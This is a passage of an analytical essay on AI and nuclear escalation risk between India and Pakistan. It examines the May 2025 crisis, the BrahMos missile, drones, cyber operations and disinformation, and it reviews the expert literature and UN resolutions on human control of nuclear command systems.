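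Much of this argument concerns the BrahMos missile, which India used in May 2025. In CISS's *Crisis by Confusion*, Zahir Kazmi, an arms control adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (not the Kazmi who studied the 2022 accident), argues that the missile is dual-capable. He points out that it can carry 200 to 300 kg, enough for a compact nuclear warhead. This shows that India could probably build a nuclear version, but doesn't show that it has. His better evidence is that India has assigned its nuclear command at least 42 Su-30 fighters, a type that can launch the BrahMos.

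India says that the BrahMos missile is purely conventional and that its nuclear command has none of them, according to ThePrint's *Trump feared India could arm BrahMos with nuclear warhead to target Pakistan*. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a 2017 US intelligence report listed two versions of the missile as conventional, but ThePrint relays a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence considered it capable of carrying a nuclear warhead. "Capable" may mean only that a warhead would fit. India probably has no nuclear-armed BrahMos, but a Pakistani radar operator could not confirm that a BrahMos in flight was conventional.

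#### Thirty seconds at Nur Khan

The best-known evidence for this danger is a remark by Rana Sanaullah, a special assistant to Sharif and a former interior minister. According to Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025), he told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir in an interview that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan air base had a nuclear warhead, and that a misunderstanding could have led to nuclear war.

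The English versions of his words come from Indian outlets and differ on who had 30 to 45 seconds to react. In Business Today, it was the "Pakistani government". In NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) and The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025), it was the military. The Week took the quotation from a video on an X account called Pakistan Untold. The difference matters because having 30 seconds to identify a missile is an ordinary problem for a radar crew, but it would be much more alarming if a prime minister had 30 seconds to decide on nuclear war.

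Later writers have treated the remark as established fact. Kumar calls it "the entire decision window" and uses it to show how good the BrahMos is. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* attributes it to "Pakistani officials" but names only Sanaullah, a politician. He was arguing that US President Donald Trump deserved credit for preventing a catastrophe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

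The number is plausible as a radar warning time. A radar can detect a low-flying missile only once it comes over the horizon, at a distance of about d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The table assumes a radar on a 20-metre mast near the base. It uses the top speed ThePrint gives for the BrahMos, about 0.96 km per second, and the slower average that Pakistan measured in 2022, 0.55 km per second.

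| Height of missile | Distance when first visible | Warning at 0.96 km/s | Warning at 0.55 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 31 km | 33 s | 57 s |
| 100 m | 60 km | 62 s | 108 s |
| 1,000 m | 149 km | 155 s | 270 s |

ThePrint reports that the missile can fly as low as 10 metres at the end of its flight, so Sanaullah's figure is consistent with a fast missile that only a local radar detected. Radars closer to the border could have detected it earlier, but India had spent two days attacking Pakistan's air-defence radars.

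Sanaullah's figure is much less convincing as an estimate of the time available for a nuclear decision. Five more minutes of tracking would not have revealed the type of warhead either. Pakistani officers did have other evidence about the warhead, because debris suggests that India had already fired conventional BrahMos missiles on 7 May. And if Pakistan keeps its warheads apart from their launchers, as Kristensen and Korda judge, it could not have fired a nuclear missile within 30 seconds. By the time it could, the BrahMos would have landed and Pakistan would have known whether the warhead was nuclear.

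Kazmi writes in a CISS article that if Pakistan detected a BrahMos missile coming from one of the Indian nuclear command's fighters, a "rational calculation might demand immediate nuclear response". That is hard to believe, because one missile could not destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces and a nuclear reply would bring Indian retaliation. In May 2025, Pakistan answered strikes on its air bases with conventional missiles and drones.

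#### The slower danger

Entanglement is more dangerous over hours than over seconds. Nur Khan air base is in the same military cantonment as the Strategic Plans Division, whose offices are just over a kilometre away. India hit the base at about 2 or 2:30 am on 10 May. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting Pakistan feared its command system would be attacked next. At about 7:30 am, reports said Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. The defence minister denied this a few hours later.

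Clary thinks India was still "several doors away from the nuclear one", though he says there isn't enough evidence to tell whether Pakistan saw it that way. Five hours is long enough for Pakistan to start moving warheads out of storage, and India might mistake that for preparation to attack. There is no public proof that Pakistan moved any.

American officials were worried even before the strike on Nur Khan. Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister on the evening of 9 May, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence. McClafferty's chronology mentions intelligence about a BrahMos launch that day. Clary suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or a change in the readiness of its nuclear weapons. A White House official would not tell the Wall Street Journal whether the BrahMos had caused the concern. The Indian embassy said it should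 not have, because India has a no-first-use policy, but this argument depends on trusting that policy.

Pakistan has since announced an Army Rocket Force with a separate command for conventional missiles. Kazmi presents this as a way to keep those missiles separate from nuclear weapons. The separation could help if Indian analysts can tell which force a launcher belongs to.

### Drones and automated air defence

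Drones pose a different problem because it may be unclear who sent them. Khan worries that if a drone strike is blamed on the wrong party and air defences respond automatically, the fighting could escalate further than anyone intended. Militants can fly drones too, and small drones already cross the border often enough that both armies treat them as routine.

Something similar happened in May 2025, without any known help from AI. India said Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles on the night of 7–8 May. India replied the next morning with strikes on air-defence sites, including one in Lahore. Pakistan publicly denied attacking, so the Indian reply looked like new aggression to the Pakistani public, and Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Clary adds that some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back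 the night before.

AI would not have solved this problem, because the confusion came from an official denial, which better software for identifying drones can't prevent. Videos and debris show that Indian air defences fired at something on both nights, and Pakistan's commanders knew what they had launched.

Misidentification is a more technical problem. By India's count, Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones on the night of 8–9 May alone. If software labelled 400 objects with 99 per cent accuracy, it would get about four wrong, and one of those might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft. People make this mistake too, as when Indian air defences shot down an Indian helicopter during the 2019 crisis. AI might well do better than a tired crew, but a faulty model could make the same error at every battery that uses it.

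A Pakistani claim may be another case. At about 1:45 am on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles, which had all landed in Indian territory. Clary found no evidence for this. He thinks Pakistan may have invented a pretext for its own missile attack or misread signs that a real Indian attack was coming.

Escalation by this route could stop early, because shooting down a drone kills nobody and gives leaders time to ask questions. The danger is greater when air-defence missiles reach across the border. Debris in Pakistan suggests that India fired its Russian-made S-400 missiles at targets inside Pakistani airspace. If an automated system were allowed to do that, it could shoot down a crewed aircraft over Pakistan before any official in Delhi knew. Pakistan would still have to decide how to respond, and losing one aircraft would not require a nuclear reply.

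### Cyber attacks and false information

#### Interference with nuclear communications

An Indian hacker trying to read Pakistani air force messages might enter a network that also carries nuclear orders. Pakistani officers who discover the intrusion can't tell whether the hacker is only reading or is also preparing to cut the link. Khan expects AI to make such operations more common by finding software flaws faster and improving spoofing. She argues that leaders who think someone has tampered with their communications or warning data may act quickly because they fear being unable to act later. She gives no example of this from South Asia.

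The public claims about May 2025 are weakly supported. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* says that Pakistan "reportedly" disabled parts of India's electricity grid and caused errors in Indian missiles, and that India disrupted Pakistani military networks. Large power cuts are hard to hide, so the claim about the grid should be easy to prove if it is true. None of these claims concerns nuclear command.

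A cyber attack on nuclear communications would also make it harder to send an order to fire, and leaders who couldn't reach their missile units couldn't launch in a panic. This is the weakest point in Khan's argument. The greater danger is that a government expecting to lose contact might give local commanders permission beforehand to fire on their own, and more people could then start a nuclear war.

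#### False stories in May 2025

False information spread widely during the fighting. According to Clary, the most provocative rumour was that India had hit an alleged nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. Social media users posted false reports of a radiation leak, and at least one video said to show the strike was years old and from another conflict. India's air force denied attacking the site. Some Indian television channels also falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen and that Karachi had been attacked.

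Generative AI makes it easier to produce new images and voices, but these stories did not require it. Reusing an old video was already easy and seems to have worked well enough.

It is not publicly known whether any of this material reached either country's leaders, or whether they believed it. The Kirana Hills rumour was unlikely to fool Pakistan's government, which could have telephoned the site. A fake about the other side's intentions would be harder to check. If Pakistani officers received a convincing recording of an Indian general ordering a nuclear strike, they couldn't disprove it by phoning their own base, but they could still compare it with satellite images and radar, and wait before responding.

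False stories can also lead the public to put pressure on leaders. If millions of Indians believe that their forces have taken Islamabad, a ceasefire will look to them like a surrender. That pressure makes deliberate escalation more likely, even if ministers know the story is false.

### Why the fighting stayed conventional

None of these routes led to nuclear use in May 2025. The fighting ended in four days, with fewer than 200 deaths by Clary's count. He found that both governments tried to limit their actions and mostly succeeded, and that they made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. Neither air force seems to have sent crewed aircraft into the other country's airspace.

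McClafferty found that both sides thought they could control escalation, although her Indian and Pakistani interviewees disagreed about how strong the incentives were to use nuclear weapons first. Their confidence is only partly reassuring, because a government that thinks it has controlled one crisis may take bigger risks in the next. In Rediff's *India's long-range missile programme aimed beyond South Asia* (2026), Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, calls his country's restraint "a deliberate and considered choice". He has an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports his claim, since Pakistan had hours between rounds of fighting in which it could have escalated further.

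Precise weapons probably helped keep deaths down. More than 50 people died in firing near the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, where the armies used mostly small arms, mortars and artillery. Clary thinks these may have been most of the deaths. India's long-range strikes hit 11 military sites in one night and killed fewer people than the same amount of explosive would have in cities. But precision also made it easier for India to attack an air base near the Strategic Plans Division. With less accurate missiles, the risk of hitting the wrong building might have deterred Indian leaders.

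One crisis that ended peacefully is also weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan have had six serious crises since their nuclear tests in 1998. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all six would still have been 53 per cent.

### Is AI the reason crises are faster?

Many articles blame AI for the speed of the 2025 crisis. The dates of the last three crises don't support this very well.

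| Crisis | From militant attack to Indian strike | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 days | India announced a ground raid; Pakistan denied it and did not strike back |
| 2019 | 12 days | An air battle the next day; Pakistan returned a captured pilot within days |
| 2025 | 15 days | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks |

India took longer to respond in 2025 than in either earlier crisis. Once the fighting started, the main rounds came half a day to a day apart, about the same pace as in 2019, but there were more of them and they reached much further.

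New weapons explain most of that. India had never before fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan had never fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and neither had used drones on this scale against the other. A BrahMos missile's flight time depends on its engine and the distance, not on AI. Even Pakistani officials who stress the danger tend to blame technology other than AI. In Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026), Sarfraz Sattar, a former head of the Strategic Plans Division, names drones, BrahMos missiles, cyber operations and electronic warfare.

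AI may have helped India plan each round faster, but nobody has published planning times with and without it. AI would matter more in a war against moving targets or one with too many drones for people to track.

Diplomacy was the slowest part of the crisis. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's director of military operations phoned his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting and didn't answer. They spoke four hours later and agreed on a ceasefire about two hours after that. Six hours was quick enough in 2025, but it might not be if AI-assisted forces could fit several more rounds of strikes into that time.

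## Why do Indian, Pakistani and outside experts read the same technology differently?

Experts from both countries were discussing AI and nuclear weapons well before the fighting of May 2025. On 25 and 26 February 2019, SIPRI and a Sri Lankan think tank, the Pathfinder Foundation, held a workshop on the subject in Colombo. Early on the second day, Indian aircraft bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot, twelve days after the suicide attack at Pulwama in Kashmir.

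Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, collected essays by eight of the participants, himself included.

| Contributor | Position in 2020 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kritika Roy | Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), New Delhi | India will be slow to put AI into nuclear or missile systems |
| Sanatan Kulshrestha | Retired Indian rear admiral | New explosives and drone swarms could rival small nuclear weapons |
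| Saima Aman Sial | CISS, Islamabad | Indian AI would make Pakistan's weapons harder to protect |
| Petr Topychkanov | Russian researcher at SIPRI | The nearest risks are false alarms and dual-capable drones |
| Dmitry Stefanovich | Research institute in Moscow | Officers who see only a machine's data may end up adopting its conclusions |
| Maaike Verbruggen | Dutch researcher in Brussels | AI in conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces |
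| Yanitra Kumaraguru | Law lecturer, Colombo | States should ban weapons that kill without real human control |
| Malinda Meegoda | Research institute in Colombo | A state could mistake a militant group's cyber attack for its rival's |

### What the 2020 volume got right and wrong

The two Indian chapters contain little about Pakistan's nuclear forces. Roy thought India's procurement was so cautious that the country would need many years, and probably "another revolution in AI", before it put the technology into its most critical systems.

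Kulshrestha worried more about conventional weapons. He predicted that bombs filled with nanoscale metal powders, or swarms of small armed drones, would soon do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb. A single bomb would fall far short. If a half-tonne warhead were twice as powerful as TNT, it would equal one tonne of TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb equalled about 15,000. A very large swarm is more plausible. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so many small bombs do more damage than one big one of the same total energy. It would still take about 600 of these half-tonne warheads to flatten the same area as the Hiroshima bomb.

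Sial noted that India was buying S-400 air-defence missiles, developing its own interceptors and extending the range of its cruise missiles, and had just shot down one of its own satellites. She argued that AI-assisted surveillance and target recognition would make these capabilities more threatening, and that Pakistan would respond with better defences or more mobile launchers. She added that Pakistan might react to what it believed about Indian AI, since neither country reveals how much AI it has.

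Sial also gives rare detail about Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, where on visits she saw systems that control entry by fingerprint, retina scan and face recognition. She quotes a description of a "fully automated" system that lets commanders monitor all strategic weapons around the clock. Topychkanov counts this as an AI-enabled system, but the description mentions only automation. The face recognition is evidence of how Pakistan guards its nuclear headquarters, but it doesn't show that Pakistan uses AI for warning or launch.

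The contributors agreed on several points despite their different nationalities. They ranked India ahead of Pakistan in military AI, and both well behind the United States, China and Russia. They thought AI could help a country command and protect its own weapons while making its rival's harder to hide. According to Topychkanov, they did not expect AI to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, though most thought it could make the nuclear balance less stable. SIPRI says the book is about why these technologies may become the focus of an arms race, which sounds more alarming than most of the chapters.

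Some of their expectations have held up. Topychkanov wrote that AI would support the forces in a conflict but not decide its outcome, and in the Indian army's account of May 2025, AI was used almost entirely for decision support. He also expected India to turn to private companies, as it has done with Sarvam. Sial was right to pay attention to the S-400, which India seems to have fired at targets in Pakistani airspace in 2025.

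Other judgements are out of date. Topychkanov wrote that India had no effective means of retaliating from submarines, but SIPRI now estimates that India has 12 warheads for them. Sial expected nuclear weapons at sea to force Pakistan to keep its warheads and missiles together, but six years later Pakistan still has none at sea. Large language models are arguably Roy's revolution in AI, and the Indian forces want to use them in conventional work. Outsiders cannot check whether she was right about nuclear systems.

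### Is India preparing for Pakistan or for China?

Many Indian writers object to the phrase "South Asia" in this debate because it leaves out China, the country that worries them most. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from India's Observer Research Foundation (ORF), begins its account of India's position with the country's two nuclear-armed neighbours. It cites the deadly 2020 clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley and the 2025 crisis with Pakistan, and concludes that India has to keep pace with both countries. On this view, promising Pakistan to hold back on AI would leave India further behind China. The range of India's newer missiles supports the claim that India plans for war with China as well as Pakistan.

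The best Pakistani argument is that India's reasons for using AI don't matter much, because software that recognises Chinese missile trucks could be retrained to recognise Pakistani ones. The CISS summary of the Islamabad conference calls India's use of AI, with American help, a serious challenge to Pakistan. The United States may be helping India because of China, but India could still use that help against Pakistan.

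The data used to train each system can help show which country it is meant for. The Indian army built its model for locating guns and missile units from 26 years of Pakistani signals, so that model is clearly for use against Pakistan. The tools that Sarvam is supposed to build, such as software that combines sensor reports, could be used on the border with either Pakistan or China. India's AI programme is aimed at both countries, and the balance between them varies by project.

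An agreement between India and Pakistan alone could therefore cover only some things. Topychkanov said in 2020 that Pakistan would like an agreement with India to limit nuclear arsenals, but India cares more about limiting China's, and China shows no interest in exchanging nuclear data with India. Limits on AI surveillance would face the same problem, because India would have to give up sensors it also uses to watch China.

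Agreements are easier to reach when neither side has to give up weapons. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, in 2005 to give notice of missile tests, and in 2007 to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. These agreements include no way to check compliance, but they did not need China's consent.

Warning data is a harder case because a promise between India and Pakistan about AI in warning systems would not apply to Chinese software. If China passed Pakistan an alert from Chinese satellites, that software might already have classified what the satellites detected as a missile.

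### Is Pakistan's lag dangerous?

Pakistan's position was a main theme of the Islamabad conference. The proceedings date it to April 2024, but several speakers refer to events in 2025, so the conference probably took place a year later.

Alice Saltini, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, said that states at a disadvantage may accept more risk when they adopt AI, especially if it promises faster decisions. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said that a state that feels outpaced may build more weapons or escalate recklessly. Both were talking about states in general, but their argument fits Pakistan, which has a smaller budget than India, no nuclear missiles at sea and only minutes of warning of an attack.

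Saltini's concern is about adopting unreliable software, which would lead to early nuclear use only if Pakistan also planned to launch on warning.

Zafar Khan doubted that the gap between India and Pakistan matters as much as people think. He told the CISS conference that AI-assisted offensives may suit a strong country fighting a weaker one that has no nuclear weapons, but that nobody knows how they would work between two nuclear powers. He added that Pakistan could find countermeasures and that AI might help defenders more than attackers. He cited 2019, when he said India's strikes failed despite its conventional superiority.

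Khan also fears that AI will tempt India to strike first. This could happen if an Indian leader overrated the software.

Pakistani officials say their country has chosen restraint. In his keynote speech, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, promoted a "Strategic Restraint Regime" for the region. Pakistan responded to India's strikes in May 2025 with conventional weapons, which gives the claim of restraint some support, and its new rocket force should add to its non-nuclear options.

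The 2025 crisis is reasonable evidence that lagging behind India in AI won't lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons early in a short air and missile war. It is much weaker evidence about a long ground war, because Pakistan wasn't losing territory in 2025 and India wasn't known to be hunting Pakistan's nuclear launchers. In a long ground war, AI would matter most if it helped Indian forces advance faster or find those launchers.

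The size of the gap is also uncertain. In an article for CISS, Sial writes that Pakistan's army started a course on AI-assisted electronic warfare in 2020 and opened a centre for emerging technologies in 2022. Neither proves much about what its forces can do, but Pakistan publishes so little that it could be more advanced than it appears.

India's programme also looks modest in ORF's account, which calls the country's defence AI "nascent". ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because politicians keep firm control of nuclear weapons. It treats the absence of firm plans as responsible behaviour, which is generous, since a country shows no restraint by not using a system it hasn't built. Pakistan's claims of restraint in AI have the same weakness.

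The same article says India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" and should upgrade its nuclear command. The stated aim is to ensure India could retaliate after an attack, but a Pakistani planner could easily read the advice as a warning.

### Is AI a new danger or more pressure on an old rivalry?

Rickli argued in Islamabad that AI changes the nature of a nuclear crisis. He said President John F. Kennedy had days to think during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while leaders in a crisis with AI might have seconds or a minute. The comparison is misleading because Kennedy had days only because nobody had launched anything, and a missile from Cuba would have left him only minutes. Indian and Pakistani leaders still had hours between rounds of attacks in May 2025.

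His better argument is about what leaders see. He described Lavender, an Israeli program that picks out people as targets. An operator gets a few seconds to approve each strike, but the program has already chosen who appears on the screen. Saltini added that AI could shape a nuclear decision through the intelligence reports leaders receive, even if it isn't part of nuclear command.

Older machines also filtered information, but officers could learn how those machines failed, as the Soviet officer Petrov had. That is much harder with a large AI model. Saltini noted that even models that set out their reasoning often give steps that don't match their answers. Keeping a human in charge doesn't solve this new problem.

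Rickli and Roy both mention a second new danger, that two automated systems could react to each other. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down so fast that, by an estimate Roy cites, about $1 trillion in value disappeared. Most of it came back within the hour. Those programs could sell shares without human approval. Something similar could happen between armies only if both India and Pakistan let software fire across the border without human approval, and there is no public evidence that either does. Rickli said that markets are a limited guide to nuclear escalation.

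Others think the problem is old, although computers are now faster. Topychkanov told the CISS conference that Soviet planners already wanted automation for air and missile defence in the 1960s, and that computers still do much the same job of sorting data from sensors. He said that whether to let a machine control nuclear weapons is a political choice, since the Cold War powers had already explored how to do it.

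The worry isn't new in South Asia either. In 1988, ten years before its nuclear tests, India warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". Roy's chapter relates AI to the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that nuclear weapons deter a big war but allow small ones. She wrote that AI adds to that instability but is not its only cause.

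One example in Sial's CISS article supports both sides. During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Sial warns that AI could now make such a fake call much more convincing. I agree that it could, but a human voice was enough to cause alarm in 2008.

Her other example is the missile that India fired by accident in 2022. She argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan had had AI-driven air defences that could respond on their own. That is a new danger, but shooting down the missile would have done no harm. A catastrophe would have required Pakistan to have authorised the software to fire back at India.

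AI accounts for little of what happened in May 2025, so "added pressure" is the better description so far. That description would no longer be adequate if either country let software retaliate by itself, or relied on a model nobody could explain to decide whether an attack had begun.

### How good is the literature?

Many of the regional experts work close to the institutions they write about. India's defence ministry funds IDSA, where Roy worked, and Kulshrestha spent more than 34 years in the navy's armament service. In Islamabad, a serving chairman of the joint chiefs gave the keynote, a former chairman had his own session, and an adviser from the Strategic Plans Division spoke on arms control. ORF runs an annual conference with India's foreign ministry.

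These ties gave Sial the access needed to describe the inside of Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, but they may also discourage experts from writing about certain subjects. Topychkanov observed that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid exploring how their own country might use nuclear weapons, or how its safety and security might fail, because this could seem to expose weaknesses. As a result, Pakistani writers study India's accidents more closely than Pakistan's, and the experts who are best able to test their country's procedures have less reason than others to publish what they find.

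Secrecy makes these differences worse. Saltini said that research on AI in nuclear command rests largely on informed guesses, because the systems are classified. Writers use scenarios instead, which can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. Some commentators also present guesses as facts. For example, Sial writes that AI-driven manipulation of social media inflamed the 2019 crisis, but cites nothing to support this.

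The group of experts is also small. Rickli wrote a chapter on AI and deterrence for SIPRI's first regional volume in 2019. Verbruggen and Sial both cited it in 2020, and he made the same argument again in Islamabad, where Topychkanov and Stefanovich also spoke. When several publications agree that AI threatens a country's ability to retaliate, they may be repeating one argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

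Very little of this work has both Indian and Pakistani authors. The SIPRI volume includes authors from both countries, but they wrote separately and don't respond to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues drew the project's overall conclusions from this workshop and others in Sweden, China and New York. The project also divided the subject by region, so China's side of the rivalry and Pakistan's were covered in different workshops. The Islamabad conference ended with a call for regional dialogue but listed no speakers from India.

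The best joint work by Indian and Pakistani experts is a 2003 study of early warning by Zia Mian, from Pakistan, and R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana, from India. Although it predates today's AI, it is still more useful than most recent commentary because readers in either country can check its missile flight times.

Experts and retired officials also meet in unofficial dialogues, known as Track II. Topychkanov's volume describes several such dialogues among China, India and Pakistan as successful but doesn't name them. Elsewhere it says the three countries have avoided discussing nuclear weapons and new technology at these meetings. Two long-running India–Pakistan series, the Ottawa Dialogue and the Chaophraya Dialogue, meet mostly in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they have done on AI.

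## Why have global pledges on human control left out India and Pakistan?

Track II meetings are private, but governments vote in public at the United Nations and usually explain their votes. That record shows that India and Pakistan were left out of only some pledges on human control of nuclear weapons. Those were promises that other governments made about their own arsenals, without inviting anyone else to join. Other texts were open to every country, so India and Pakistan could choose whether to support them.

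Both governments now say that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to agree on whether a pledge should also cover the radar software and advice that leaders rely on when they decide, and much of the argument at the UN is about this.

### Seven texts in four years

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France published a joint statement for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and several later texts borrowed this wording. The treaty recognises only these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, because it reserves the term for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

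The word "informing" makes this promise broad. If a president decides to launch because a warning centre has reported incoming missiles, that report was critical to informing the decision, so the promise requires that people helped produce it.

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on military AI, which ended with a general call for responsible use. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. An early version repeated the nuclear promise of 2022, but the final version of November 2023 leaves it out. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration. India and Pakistan have not, but their absence is weak evidence of their views on nuclear command, since the final text contains no promise about it.

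The "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, restored the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, in wording close to that of 2022. About 60 governments supported it. China attended but did not support it, and India did not support it either. Pakistan appears to have supported it, but secondary accounts of who signed are unreliable, partly because governments could add their names later. If Pakistan signed, it has already accepted the broad wording in a voluntary document.

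On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such promise China and the United States had made together. It is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not what informs it.

The UN General Assembly adopted its own resolution, 80/23, in December 2025. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the governments present signed the closing document. The United States and China declined, so the summits now have less influence than they did at the start.

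| Text | Could India and Pakistan have joined? | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US–British–French statement, 2022 | No | Yes, where they are critical to the decision |
| Hague summit call, 2023 | Yes | No nuclear promise |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No nuclear promise in the final version |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Yes, where they are critical to the decision |
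| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, by voting for it | Yes |

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico wrote the resolution and began consulting other governments in July 2025. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting of the UN's disarmament committee, Mexico's delegate stressed that the resolution created no new body and cost nothing.

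The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems (NC3), including any that contain AI, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that their NC3 will stay under human oversight and that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself. Governments may choose to tell others how they put this into practice, as long as this does not harm their national security. The rest of the resolution calls for more talks and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The preamble also urges other states to make declarations like the one by Biden and Xi.

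It is debatable whether the second paragraph applies to India and Pakistan. Neither is a "nuclear-weapon state" as the NPT defines the term, although both are in the ordinary sense. India could hardly use the NPT definition as an excuse, since its delegate told the same committee that India is a responsible nuclear-weapon state.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, analysed their votes and summarised their reasons.

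| State | Earlier joint promise on human control | Vote | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 and 2024 | Against | Text leaves out AI's benefits for NC3 |
| Britain, France | 2022 | Against | The same |
| China | 2024 | Abstained | Similar |
| Russia | None | Against | Too early for the Assembly to act |
| India | None | Abstained | Concepts unclear; AI may improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | None on nuclear command alone | Abstained | Too narrow; ignores differences between states |
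| Israel, North Korea | None | Against | Not given by RSIS |

Four of these governments had already promised human control, yet none of them voted for the resolution, so an abstention is poor evidence that India or Pakistan wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

Some states without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Japan also abstained, saying the text should balance AI's risks against its opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). In the same session, far more governments supported a broader resolution on military AI. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives the committee vote as 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Russia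 opposed both resolutions.

### India's reasons for abstaining

In its official explanation for abstaining, India (2025) accepted that AI in NC3 raises questions and stated that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". It gave three reasons: the subject needs more deliberation because states don't share an understanding of the main concepts; AI could improve NC3; and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

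The complaint about concepts is fair. Russia also complained that states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Even Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, said the text doesn't address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons.

A government could describe very different arrangements as human control. Suppose software at an Indian radar station detects a missile. An officer might have to approve the alarm before it reaches Delhi. Or the alarm might go out unless an officer cancels it within 20 seconds, about a tenth of the time India might have left. Or an engineer might set the alarm's threshold in peacetime, with nobody checking individual alarms after that.

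But this is an odd reason to withhold support, because the resolution's most concrete step was to schedule the further discussion that India wanted.

India also reasonably objected that the resolution says too little about AI's benefits. The resolution mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, such as checking that states keep their promises. It does not mention that software could reduce false alarms. Australia, which supported the resolution, also wanted it to say more about AI's opportunities.

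However, the resolution would allow India to use AI for such work, because the first paragraph explicitly covers systems that contain AI and calls only for human control and oversight of them. The resolution would be a problem for India only if it wanted to run part of NC3 without that supervision, or feared that other governments would later interpret "oversight" strictly.

India's wish to keep its options open probably explains its vote better than the other reasons it gave. The United States, Britain and France objected for the same reason. This explanation also fits the fact that the resolution covers the whole system, while India's own promise covers the decision. Wanting to keep its options open does not show that India has put AI into its nuclear command or plans to.

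The remark about stigma is the weakest of the three. A rule that people must supervise a reactor doesn't stigmatise nuclear power.

### Pakistan's reasons

The RSIS summary is the main source for Pakistan's case. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks from AI and nuclear weapons that arise outside NC3. It also argued that the text did not account for differences in how states run their NC3 and what they disclose about it.

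The two objections are in tension, because meeting the first would require a text that covers more activities, while meeting the second would require giving each state more freedom in how it applies the text.

Pakistan's call for a wider text is consistent with its other statements. At the same First Committee session, it said that AI-enabled weapons raise nuclear risks, particularly when they operate without meaningful human control, and leave less time for decisions. In an earlier paper for the UN on military AI, Pakistan listed surveillance and decision support among the uses that need attention, and warned of miscalculation if states combine AI with their nuclear posture.

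Pakistan is right on the substance. An Indian drone that tracks Pakistani launchers could affect a nuclear crisis without being part of any country's NC3, and the resolution wouldn't apply to it. Pakistan, probably the weaker side in military AI, would also gain from wider rules. A promise limited to nuclear command would require little of India and wouldn't restrict the Indian programmes that worry Pakistan.

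Pakistan judges other proposals in the same way. In October 2025, it rejected a treaty that would ban only new production of nuclear material, because states with large stocks could keep them. It called such proposals "cost-free" for those who make them.

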